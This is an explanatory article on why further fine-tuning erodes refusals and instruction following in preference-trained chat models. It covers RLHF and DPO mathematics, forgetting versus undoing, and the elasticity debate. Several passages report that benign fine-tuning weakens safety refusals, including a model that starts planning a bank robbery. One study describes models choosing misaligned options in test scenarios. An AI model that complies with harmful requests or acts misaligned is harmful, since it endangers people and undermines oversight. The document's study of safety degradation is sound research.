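# How further fine-tuning erodes preference-trained behaviour in language models, and how that behaviour is restored

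## How a chat model is trained, and what it means to update it

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. It answers questions, follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests. Organisations that use such a model often want to train it further on their own text, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes one case. The company wanted an assistant for its staff with knowledge of its internal documents, which even a very large model trained on public text would lack. Thinking Machines took Qwen3-8B, an openly available chat model that already followed instructions well, and trained it on the documents. The model learned a good deal of their content, but afterwards it followed instructions much less reliably.

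Mistral AI, a French developer, now sells this sort of training through Forge, a platform companies can use to train models on their internal documentation, code and operational records. Understanding why training on company documents might erode a model's preference-trained behaviour requires knowing how the model acquired that behaviour.

### The stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

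The first stage, pretraining, runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step therefore makes the text it trains on more probable, whatever its quality. A wrong answer in a forum post counts as much as a right one in a textbook. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective misaligned because predicting web pages is a different task from doing what a user asks. Their system, OpenAI's InstructGPT, added two further training stages,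 and later chat models followed this pattern.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good replies to sample prompts and the developer trains the model to predict them. The loss is the same cross-entropy, now for a reply $y$ given a prompt $x$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

OpenAI had about 13,000 training prompts for this stage and went through them sixteen times. After the first pass, the model was getting worse at predicting replies that OpenAI had held back from training. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the extra passes improved people's ratings of its output, so next-token loss is evidently a poor measure of how much people like the replies.

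Preference training works on that directly. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the company used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives a reply a score $r(x,y)$. Only the difference between two replies' scores enters the reward model's own loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that one could add any constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing anything, so a score places a reply relative to its rivals and has no absolute meaning. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises this quantity:

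$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalises moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the model may drift towards strange replies that the reward model scores too highly.

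The objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In other words, the ideal result of preference training is the reference model with the odds shifted towards replies that score well. Suppose the reference model refuses some dangerous request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, and a refusal scores two points higher than compliance. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal model refuses 45% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it refuses 86% of the time. Compliance stays possible in both cases. Real training only approximates this solution, but the picture of shifted odds is a useful one to keep in mind when the odds later shift back.

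Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Given a model that is optimal for some reward, it calculates that reward from the model's probabilities relative to the reference model's. A developer can therefore fit the human comparisons by adjusting the chat model's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model. "Preference training" covers both methods.

OpenAI's contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, the company's earlier pretrained model, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also report that the InstructGPT models obeyed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs, were better suited to the role of a customer assistant, and made up facts about half as often when they worked from a supplied text. SFT produced part of the improvement, and preference training added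 to it. Refusals became prominent somewhat later. When labelling InstructGPT's training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. Lambert and Timbers (2026) note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Training recipes have kept changing. Lambert and Timbers describe a shift in 2024 towards SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In 2026 several developers have trained many specialist models and merged them into one general model by on-policy distillation. The general model trains on its own samples while a teacher model scores every token. Most of these recipes still start with next-token training and end with a stage that scores the model's replies.

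### KL divergence, in two directions

The penalty in the formula above is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between a target distribution and a model's distribution depends on its direction. Forward KL averages over text that the target produces and is large when the model gives that text too little probability. Reverse KL averages over text that the model produces and is large when that text is improbable under the target.

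Suppose the target gives two answers 50% probability each, while the model gives the first 99% and the second 1%. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. The reverse KL is smaller because it weights each answer by how often the model writes it, so the model's low probability on the second answer has little effect. The forward KL weights that answer by the target's 50%.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) shows algebraically that both kinds of training fit this description. Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the distribution of example replies to the model, since the two differ only by a constant. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to the optimal distribution $\pi^*$. In practice, the two kinds of training differ in which text they average over. Reinforcement learning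 uses on-policy data, which is text sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Text from any other source, such as a company's documents, is off-policy.

### Updating a finished model

A chat model's aligned checkpoint is its saved weights after preference training. From there, its owner can change the model in several ways. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* lists pretraining on internal data, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning among the methods on Mistral's platform.

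- **Continued pretraining** means next-token training on raw documents: manuals, reports, code, medical literature. Thinking Machines and some others call it mid-training. Nobody has to write prompts or label anything, which is much of its appeal.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** means next-token training on example prompts and replies. It can be quite small. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used 1,600 examples and 200 training steps for each of their standard runs.
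- **A further round of reinforcement learning** requires some way to score replies, whether a reward model, human graders or a program that checks answers.

Continued pretraining and SFT both train the model to predict the next token. This objective contains no reward and, in its plain form, no penalty for moving away from the aligned checkpoint. If the new data contains no dangerous requests, the model's responses to such requests do not affect the loss, so its refusals can weaken even as the loss falls. They may weaken as a side effect of learning something else, or because the new text itself favours different behaviour. The second case can be called objective undoing.

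Many owners do not train all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs fewer computing resources. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. For that matrix, a LoRA of rank 16, the size that Cao and colleagues used, trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An owner who has kept $B$ and $A$ separate from $W$ can remove them and return to the original model. But while they are in place, they can alter the layer's output for any prompt, including prompts unrelated to the new data.

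### Forgetting, and the tax in the other direction

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a learned ability or behaviour as a side effect of later training on something else. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to the digits, then trained it to add two. Its score on the first set of sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and to zero within fifteen. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment and gives the explanation that has lasted. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so changing the weights for a new task disturbs what it learned for the old ones.

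A network that scores zero on a task may still retain some of what it learned. French also describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it seemed to have forgotten. Often it relearned very quickly, although later studies found cases of more severe damage. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of how models learn in sequence, cites evidence that part of the apparent forgetting in language models is a recoverable loss of "task alignment", with the underlying knowledge still in place. This matters to an owner who wants the old behaviour back, because a dormant behaviour should be easier to restore than a missing one.

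Preference training can itself cause forgetting. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing next-token updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and their contractors liked the replies as much as before. Forgetting persists in a milder form. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question before and after training, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in an average score. After instruction tuning, the models had forgotten a low to moderate share of what they had known, mostly about culture and general knowledge, but were clearly better at mathematics.

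Some of the older evidence on forgetting in language models comes from encoders, such as Google's BERT of 2018, whereas nearly all of today's chat models are decoders. An encoder processes a whole passage at once, so each token's representation depends on the words both before and after it. BERT's pretraining consists largely of filling in hidden words, and its users typically fine-tune it to classify or label text. A decoder predicts each token using only the tokens before it, which lets it write text. Experiments on BERT can provide evidence about catastrophic forgetting, but not about the loss of learned refusals or manners, because BERT never had preference training.

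### Measuring what an update costs

Two measures recur in this research. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a simple program can check. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, using no commas, putting the whole answer in JSON (a data format) or finishing with a given phrase. Because a program marks the replies, the test is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it. It is also narrow, since a reply can pass every check and still be rude or wrong.

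IFEval yields four scores, because it measures either the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction or the share of individual instructions followed, and each can be marked strictly or loosely. Under loose marking, a reply can still pass if it has asterisks around a required phrase or an introductory line before the answer. Loose marking can also pass replies that break an instruction, for example when deleting the first line brings an overlong reply under its word limit. In 2023 GPT-4 scored from 77% to 85% depending on which score was used, so IFEval figures from different papers may not be comparable, and before-and-after comparisons within a paper are safer.

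Harmful compliance is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils when it should refuse. Cao and colleagues gave each model 288 such requests and used two other language models as judges. Each judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative in place of the requested help), compliance or incoherent text. Only compliance counts towards the measure. For the models trained with LoRA, the judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases.

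Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refused a request for instructions on how to rob a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, it began a numbered plan whose first step was to research the bank's security. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused. Neither dataset contained anything suggesting that robbing banks is acceptable.

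Compliance rates also differ widely between models before any update. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests and Ministral-8B, a chat model from Mistral, with 24.3%, so the increase from a model's own aligned checkpoint is more informative than its final compliance rate.

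## Two ways next-token training can remove a learned preference

Suppose a company trains its chat model on ten years of e-mails from its support staff. Preference training had taught the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The staff rarely did that, and after the update the model rarely does either. It also complies with some dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The two behaviours weakened for different reasons. Asking for clarification conflicted with the e-mails, so no model could have matched them and kept the habit. Nothing in the e-mails conflicted with refusing dangerous requests, since no customer had ever sent one, so the loss of those refusals was a side effect of the training.

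The lost refusals are a case of catastrophic forgetting. The lost questions are a case of objective undoing, which is a descriptive label and not an established term. Common definitions of forgetting don't separate the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines forgetting by training steps on new data $B$ that sharply raise the loss on old data $A$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_t) \;\Rightarrow\; L_A(\theta_{t+1}) \gg L_A(\theta_t)$$

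In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues measure the average fall in accuracy on tasks other than the target task. Both measures would register the lost refusals and the lost questions without distinguishing between them. But the two losses need different remedies, and the mathematics of preference training shows why.

### How preference training shifts the odds

The optimum of preference training, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, has a short proof. For a single prompt $x$, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. Dividing that objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a quantity to minimise, and both terms then fit under one logarithm:

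$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y)}\right], \qquad q(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The denominator $q$ is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives $\pi^*(y \mid x)$. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

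$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, gives the full derivation.

The result is easiest to read as a statement about two replies, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

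Preference training adds a number to the log-odds, and that number is the learned preference.

Now the owner trains the model on new text, in which $y$ follows $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$. The next-token loss for this prompt is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. The loss reaches its minimum when $\pi_\theta = p$, with no reward or reference term to hold the learned preference in place. The aligned checkpoint supplies the starting weights and has no further influence on where the minimum lies.

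### A worked example of undoing

Suppose a base model gives the preferred reply to some prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model scores that reply one point above the only alternative. With $\beta = 0.25$, preference training adds $1/\beta = 4$ to the log-odds. The odds rise from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^4 \approx 13.6$, so the model now gives the preferred reply about 93% of the time.

The owner then trains this model on text in which the preferred reply appears 20% of the time. The loss starts at

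$$-0.2 \ln 0.932 - 0.8 \ln 0.068 \approx 2.16 \text{ nats}$$

The loss, measured in nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), falls until the model also gives the reply 20% of the time. It is then 0.50 nats, the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. Training has removed the whole 4 from the log-odds. With a reward of 1 for the preferred reply and 0 for the other, the preference objective has meanwhile dropped from 0.62 to 0.20, but nobody computes that objective during the update, so an engineer watching the loss would see a successful run.

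The model ends at 20% because the text contains the reply 20% of the time. The base model's rate was also 20%, but that did not affect the result. If the text had contained the reply 60% of the time, the model would have ended at 60%, and at 99% the update would have strengthened the preference. The match with the base model is realistic, though, because much of the text companies fine-tune on is ordinary human writing, as is much of a pretraining corpus. Removing a preference will therefore often look like a return to the base model.

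### A worked example of forgetting

The example here is a very small model whose only decision is whether to open its reply with a caution. The log-odds of a caution are $w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the prompt mentions something dangerous and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 for every request. Preference training has left the weights at $w = (3, 0)$. A risky prompt, $(1, 1)$, has log-odds of 3 and gets a caution 95% of the time. An ordinary prompt, $(0, 1)$, has log-odds of 0 and gets a caution 50% of the time.

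The new data contains only ordinary prompts, and about 12% of the replies open with a caution, which corresponds to log-odds of −2. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to the matching feature of the prompt. An ordinary prompt has $x_1 = 0$, so only $w_2$ changes, and training ends at $w = (3, -2)$. The log-odds for the risky prompt are now $3 - 2 = 1$, and the probability of a caution has fallen from 95% to 73%, although the new data included no risky prompts. If the two prompts shared no features, so that the risky one was $(1, 0)$, the probability would have stayed at 95%.

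The weights $(5, -2)$ would keep caution on the risky prompt at 95% and fit the new data as well as $(3, -2)$ does. Because the next-token loss is the same at both, it does not push training towards $(5, -2)$. The owner could get there by adding some risky prompts with mostly cautious replies, without worsening the fit on the ordinary prompts. In the undoing example, no weights can both fit the new data and keep the old preference, because both involve the same prompt. If the owner mixed equal amounts of text in which the preferred reply to that prompt appears 93% and 20% of the time, the model would settle at about 57% and match neither.

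### An exact test, and where it applies

These examples suggest a way to divide any loss between the two causes. Imagine an ideal update that reproduces the new data on every prompt the data contains and answers every other prompt exactly as the aligned checkpoint did. Let $S$ be the rate of the preferred behaviour on some set of test prompts. Then

$$S_{\text{aligned}} - S_{\text{after}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{aligned}} - S_{\text{ideal}})}_{\text{undoing}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{after}})}_{\text{forgetting}}$$

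In the first example, undoing accounts for the full drop of 73 percentage points. In the second, forgetting accounts for the full drop of 22 points on the risky prompt. The second bracket can be negative, for example when the owner stops training before the model fully matches the text.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that draws the line in nearly the same place. They consider a developer who mixes safety examples into the new training data with weight $\lambda$, and ask how much worse the model must then do on the new task. The extra loss $G_f$ is at most

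$$G_f \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is the fraction of the safety data with prompt $x$, and $\hat{\mu}(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the distributions of replies to $x$ in the safety data and the task data. A prompt adds nothing to the sum if it appears in only one dataset or has the same distribution of replies in both. If the datasets share no prompts, a model can learn the task without losing its safe replies, so any loss of those replies is forgetting.

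The theorem assumes that the model can represent both sets of replies exactly. For their experiments, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on Orca, which contains general instructions with answers by GPT-4. They then fine-tuned it on other tasks with Orca mixed in. Task performance fell least with code-editing data, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and fell more with Alpaca, whose everyday requests resemble Orca's. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence about refusals, because the researchers used Orca in place of the safety data and measured only next-token loss.

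### Cases that blur the line

The test depends on what counts as the same prompt. Real test prompts rarely appear word for word in the training data, and a model generalises from the prompts it has seen to others like them.

After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to plan a bank robbery instead of refusing. If prompts are compared one by one, the lost refusal counts as forgetting, because Alpaca's everyday requests do not conflict with refusing to help rob a bank. But if the model treats all chat requests as one kind of prompt, the same loss looks like undoing, because nearly every request in the data receives help. Both can happen in a single update, as they do in the small model above. Undoing lowers caution on ordinary prompts from 50% to 12%, and the weight that carries this change, $w_2$, also lowers caution on the risky prompt.

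Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, kept the new data fixed and varied how the model learned to refuse. They taught copies of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to refuse harmful prompts using four sets of replies, which ranged from a single fixed sentence to refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic and technical. They then trained every copy on Alpaca. At the same level of safety, copies trained on narrower refusals lost safety faster. The Alpaca data was the same each time, so its content cannot explain the difference, and forgetting seems the better description. However, the researchers had also trained all the models on Alpaca at the start, to teach them basic instruction following, so the last stage took them back to familiar data.

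Raw documents such as manuals have no user or reply, and they lack the marker tokens that chat software puts around each turn of a conversation. Their contexts barely overlap with those of a chat, so by this test the decline in instruction following that Thinking Machines observed after training on internal documents is mostly forgetting. However, some raw documents, such as FAQ pages and forum threads, contain questions and answers. If the model treats these as similar to a chat, their style competes with the one it learned from preference training.

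Chat data also varies in format, and training that undoes one behaviour can make a model forget another. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked 15,000 harmless examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset, by the size of the gradient each produced in an aligned model. Those with the largest gradients were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied text. Their answers were terse, whereas the aligned model would have written at length. Although the mismatch was in the length of answers, training on these examples weakened refusals more than training on examples from the middle of the ranking.

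*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single tokens. It attributes most forgetting to "confident conflicts", where the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and the data contains another. The way the loss is calculated may explain this. If the model gave the token in the data a probability of 0.5%, the loss is 5.3 nats however the other 99.5% was divided. If that 99.5% was spread over thousands of tokens, a training step mainly raises the probability of the token in the data. But if almost all of it was on one other token, the step also has to lower that token's probability sharply, which changes any other behaviour that relies on the same weights. When the researchers reduced the influence of the conflicting tokens on training, models with 4 to 32 billion weights forgot less.

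Training an aligned checkpoint on its own replies should be harmless only if they are fresh, unfiltered samples. In that case $p = \pi_\theta$ at the start, so the loss is already at its minimum and the training steps average out to zero. In practice an owner keeps the good replies and discards the rest, which shifts the target away from the model's own distribution and toward the replies that were kept. Saving one reply per prompt and training on it repeatedly shifts the target further, because that reply now has probability 1 in the data. Chen and colleagues trained chat models on their own correct answers and still found substantial forgetting on other tasks. Cutting the learning rate to one-tenth reduced the forgetting, but the models then fell short on the target task even with more passes through the data.

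### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation, which they call elasticity, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that an aligned model is like a stretched spring, and that even a little further training lets it return towards the distribution it learned in pretraining. If they are right, the content of the new data matters less than the distinction between forgetting and undoing implies, because the tendency to revert comes from pretraining.

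A model that assigns probability $P$ to a text can encode that text in about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so lowering the next-token loss is the same as shortening the code. The researchers therefore treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. They represent its limited capacity with a tree of possible token sequences, which the model captures only down to a certain depth.

The next premise concerns the size of the datasets. When one compressor has to handle several datasets, each branch of its tree gets an average of the branch's probabilities in those datasets, weighted by their size. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. The central theorem is

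$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, adding new data changes the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast. The comparison with springs comes from here. Two springs joined end to end carry the same force, and the softer one stretches further. The small alignment dataset corresponds to the soft spring.

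The researchers derive two predictions from this. The first, resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so moving it away is harder than moving it back. The second, rebound, is that a model returns to that distribution faster the further alignment has moved it away.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large, such as 0.167 backward against 0.235 forward for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, and sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.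 However, training loss includes the entropy of the target text, so the backward loss may have been lower because earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text. In that case, it would not show that the models return to their earlier behaviour more easily.

To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task these were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and in the other they were safe and unsafe replies to questions. Models with more positive training had scores that started higher, fell faster and ended lower, and in every case the fall slowed after the first few hundred negative examples. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining, among versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion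 tokens. The pattern also appeared when the researchers put the negative data first, and when they used DPO for the reversal.

The faster fall can be explained without a pull towards pretraining. In the example of undoing, the push on the log-odds is proportional to the gap between the model's rate and the text's. With text at 20%, the log-odds of a model at 93% therefore start falling almost twice as fast as those of a model at 60%. Larger and longer-pretrained models may also learn any new data more quickly, whichever direction it moves them. But the models with more positive training also ended lower, which is harder to explain this way. With a single log-odds, the model that started higher would stay higher until both reached 20%. Their lower final rate is the best evidence in the paper for something beyond ordinary fitting.

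### Objections and published replies

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, but a chat model is trained on them in sequence, and by the time of the update the pretraining text no longer contributes to the loss. In a joint mixture, alignment data a thousand times smaller than the pretraining corpus would hardly affect the model's replies, yet preference training can raise a reply's probability from 20% to 93%. The theorem therefore does not describe an aligned checkpoint very well. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities in each follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with identical parameters. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

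The sign of the proof's result is also a problem. The paper defines $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as a constant minus the compression rate, so they rise when compression improves. In the proof, $\gamma_2$ rises as new data arrives. Taken literally, this means the new data makes the model slightly better at compressing the alignment data, but the paper interprets the rise as a deterioration. The experiments do not depend on the proof, but it supports them less than it appears to.

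Another objection is that the second round of training in the rebound experiments always used examples opposed to the first, either unfavourable reviews after favourable ones or unsafe replies after safe ones. This is a plain case of objective undoing, so the results cannot show whether training on a manual or a set of mathematics problems would move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

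The fullest published reply is the study by Huang and colleagues. They reproduced the rapid reversal and found it in the other direction as well. Models trained to give harmful advice recovered after a few steps on good advice. But they attribute the reversal to something other than the pretraining corpus. In the simplest version of their theory, with two possible replies and training examples that affect only their own prompt, the change in the preferred reply's probability is proportional to

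$$\underbrace{(p^+ - p^-)}_{\text{driving force}} \;-\; \underbrace{(\pi^+ - \pi^-)}_{\text{rebound force}}$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the frequencies of the preferred and the other reply in the new text, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's current probabilities for them. For a model at 93% and text at 20%, the text contributes −0.60 and the model's own confidence contributes −0.86. The size of the pretraining corpus appears nowhere, and the rebound term vanishes when the model gives each reply half the time, whatever the base model did. This is a different claim from elasticity, even though both use the word "rebound".

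In their most direct test, they checked whether a model that behaves like its base model again has also returned to the base model's output distribution. They trained Gemma-2-2B to reply safely, then trained it on unsafe replies until its safety rate was within half a percentage point of where it began. If the model had returned to its earlier distribution, it should have given the safe replies the same probability as before. In one run, the base model gave the tokens of those replies an average log-probability of −1.376, or a typical probability of about 25% per token. After reversal, the average was −1.152 (32%) for the model first given 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 (35%) for the one given 1,024. None of the reversed models returned to the base value in any of three runs on each of four tasks. Models given more of the original training also relearned the behaviour faster.

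Huang and colleagues consider these results compatible with elasticity but not explained by it alone. Their own theory has only indirect support, because they could not measure the two forces in a model of this size. They also assume that one training example's influence on another stays roughly stable, which may not hold in longer or larger runs. Finally, they used SFT to teach the safe behaviour, so the results may not apply to models that learned it from DPO or reinforcement learning.

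Evidence from harmless data is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on corpora that differed in how they portrayed AI systems, then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. The model trained on many accounts of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on the unfiltered corpus, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The effect of pretraining persisted through later training, which fits the idea of resistance. But when the researchers then fine-tuned their models on harmless data, they found no evidence of the rebound that elasticity predicts. They trained each model only once and tested it with two-option questions, so they could have missed a small rebound.

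Bach and colleagues, also using harmless data, did find that fine-tuning moved models towards their pretrained base. They measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and both its pretrained base and its aligned checkpoint.

| Model | Dolly examples used | KL to pretrained model | KL to aligned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | middle of the ranking | 0.18 | 0.17 |
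| Llama-3.1-8B | largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | middle of the ranking | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients moved the result closer to the pretrained model and further from the aligned one, but Llama stayed much closer to its aligned checkpoint. These examples also pushed the weights back along the path that alignment had taken slightly more than the mid-ranked examples did, but only in the final layer, and the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

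Undoing could produce the same figures. Dolly's short, human-written answers probably resemble pretraining text more than they resemble a chat model's long replies, so a model that fitted them would move towards its base. Fine-tuning on harmless text that resembles neither the base model's output nor the chat model's would distinguish the two explanations. A pull towards pretraining should still move the model towards its base, whereas ordinary fitting would move it towards the new text.

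## What BERT and other encoder models showed

Between 2019 and 2023, much of the research on how fine-tuning changes language models used encoders, mainly BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Several remedies for chat models have precedents in that work.

BERT's pretraining consists mostly of predicting hidden words in text. This masked-word prediction is the encoder's counterpart of next-token prediction, and both use a cross-entropy loss. Training an encoder on a labelled task can erode its masked-word prediction, and training a tuned encoder on more raw text can erode what it learned from the labels. A company that trains its aligned checkpoint on internal documents is in a position much more like the second case, but researchers studied the first more.

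### What task tuning did to masked-word prediction

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) fine-tuned copies of a 12-layer BERT on several tasks, including recognising names, marking the answer to a question in a passage, and ranking search results. For each of these tasks, they replaced BERT's word-prediction layer with a task-specific output layer. To find out how much of BERT's ability to predict words remained, they froze each copy, trained a new word-prediction layer on top of it, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. They also trained two copies on raw text with the masked-word objective.

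| Training after pretraining | Masked-word loss | Known facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | – |
| Ranking search results | 2.06 | 35% |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 2.78 | 53% |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | 2.93 | 55% |
| Recognising names | 3.76 | not given |
| Masked words, SQuAD passages | 1.76 | 24% |
| Masked words, MS MARCO passages | 1.93 | 42% |

A loss of 2.12 means that BERT typically gave the hidden word a probability of about 12%. After training on names, that probability fell to about 2%. The ranking model seems to have lost none of its ability to predict hidden words, but its new prediction layer was trained on text from the same collection as the test, which may have slightly improved its result.

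The last column comes from fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___." The researchers attached a prediction layer to each of BERT's 12 layers. They counted a fact as lost if the original model could answer correctly from at least one layer and the fine-tuned model could not from any. Only the model's top guess counted, so some of the "lost" facts may have just slipped to second place.

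The two copies of BERT trained on raw text are the most relevant to continued pretraining. Their masked-word loss fell, but they lost 24% and 42% of the facts stored in the original BERT. They also gained new facts, equal to 22% and 31% of the original number. A chat model trained further on documents is therefore likely to lose some knowledge even as its loss falls.

Training more intensively on new facts did more damage. When Wallat and colleagues trained BERT on the test sentences themselves for ten rounds, it answered between 87% and 99% of them correctly, depending on the test set, but its masked-word loss on ordinary text rose from 2.12 to 5.42.

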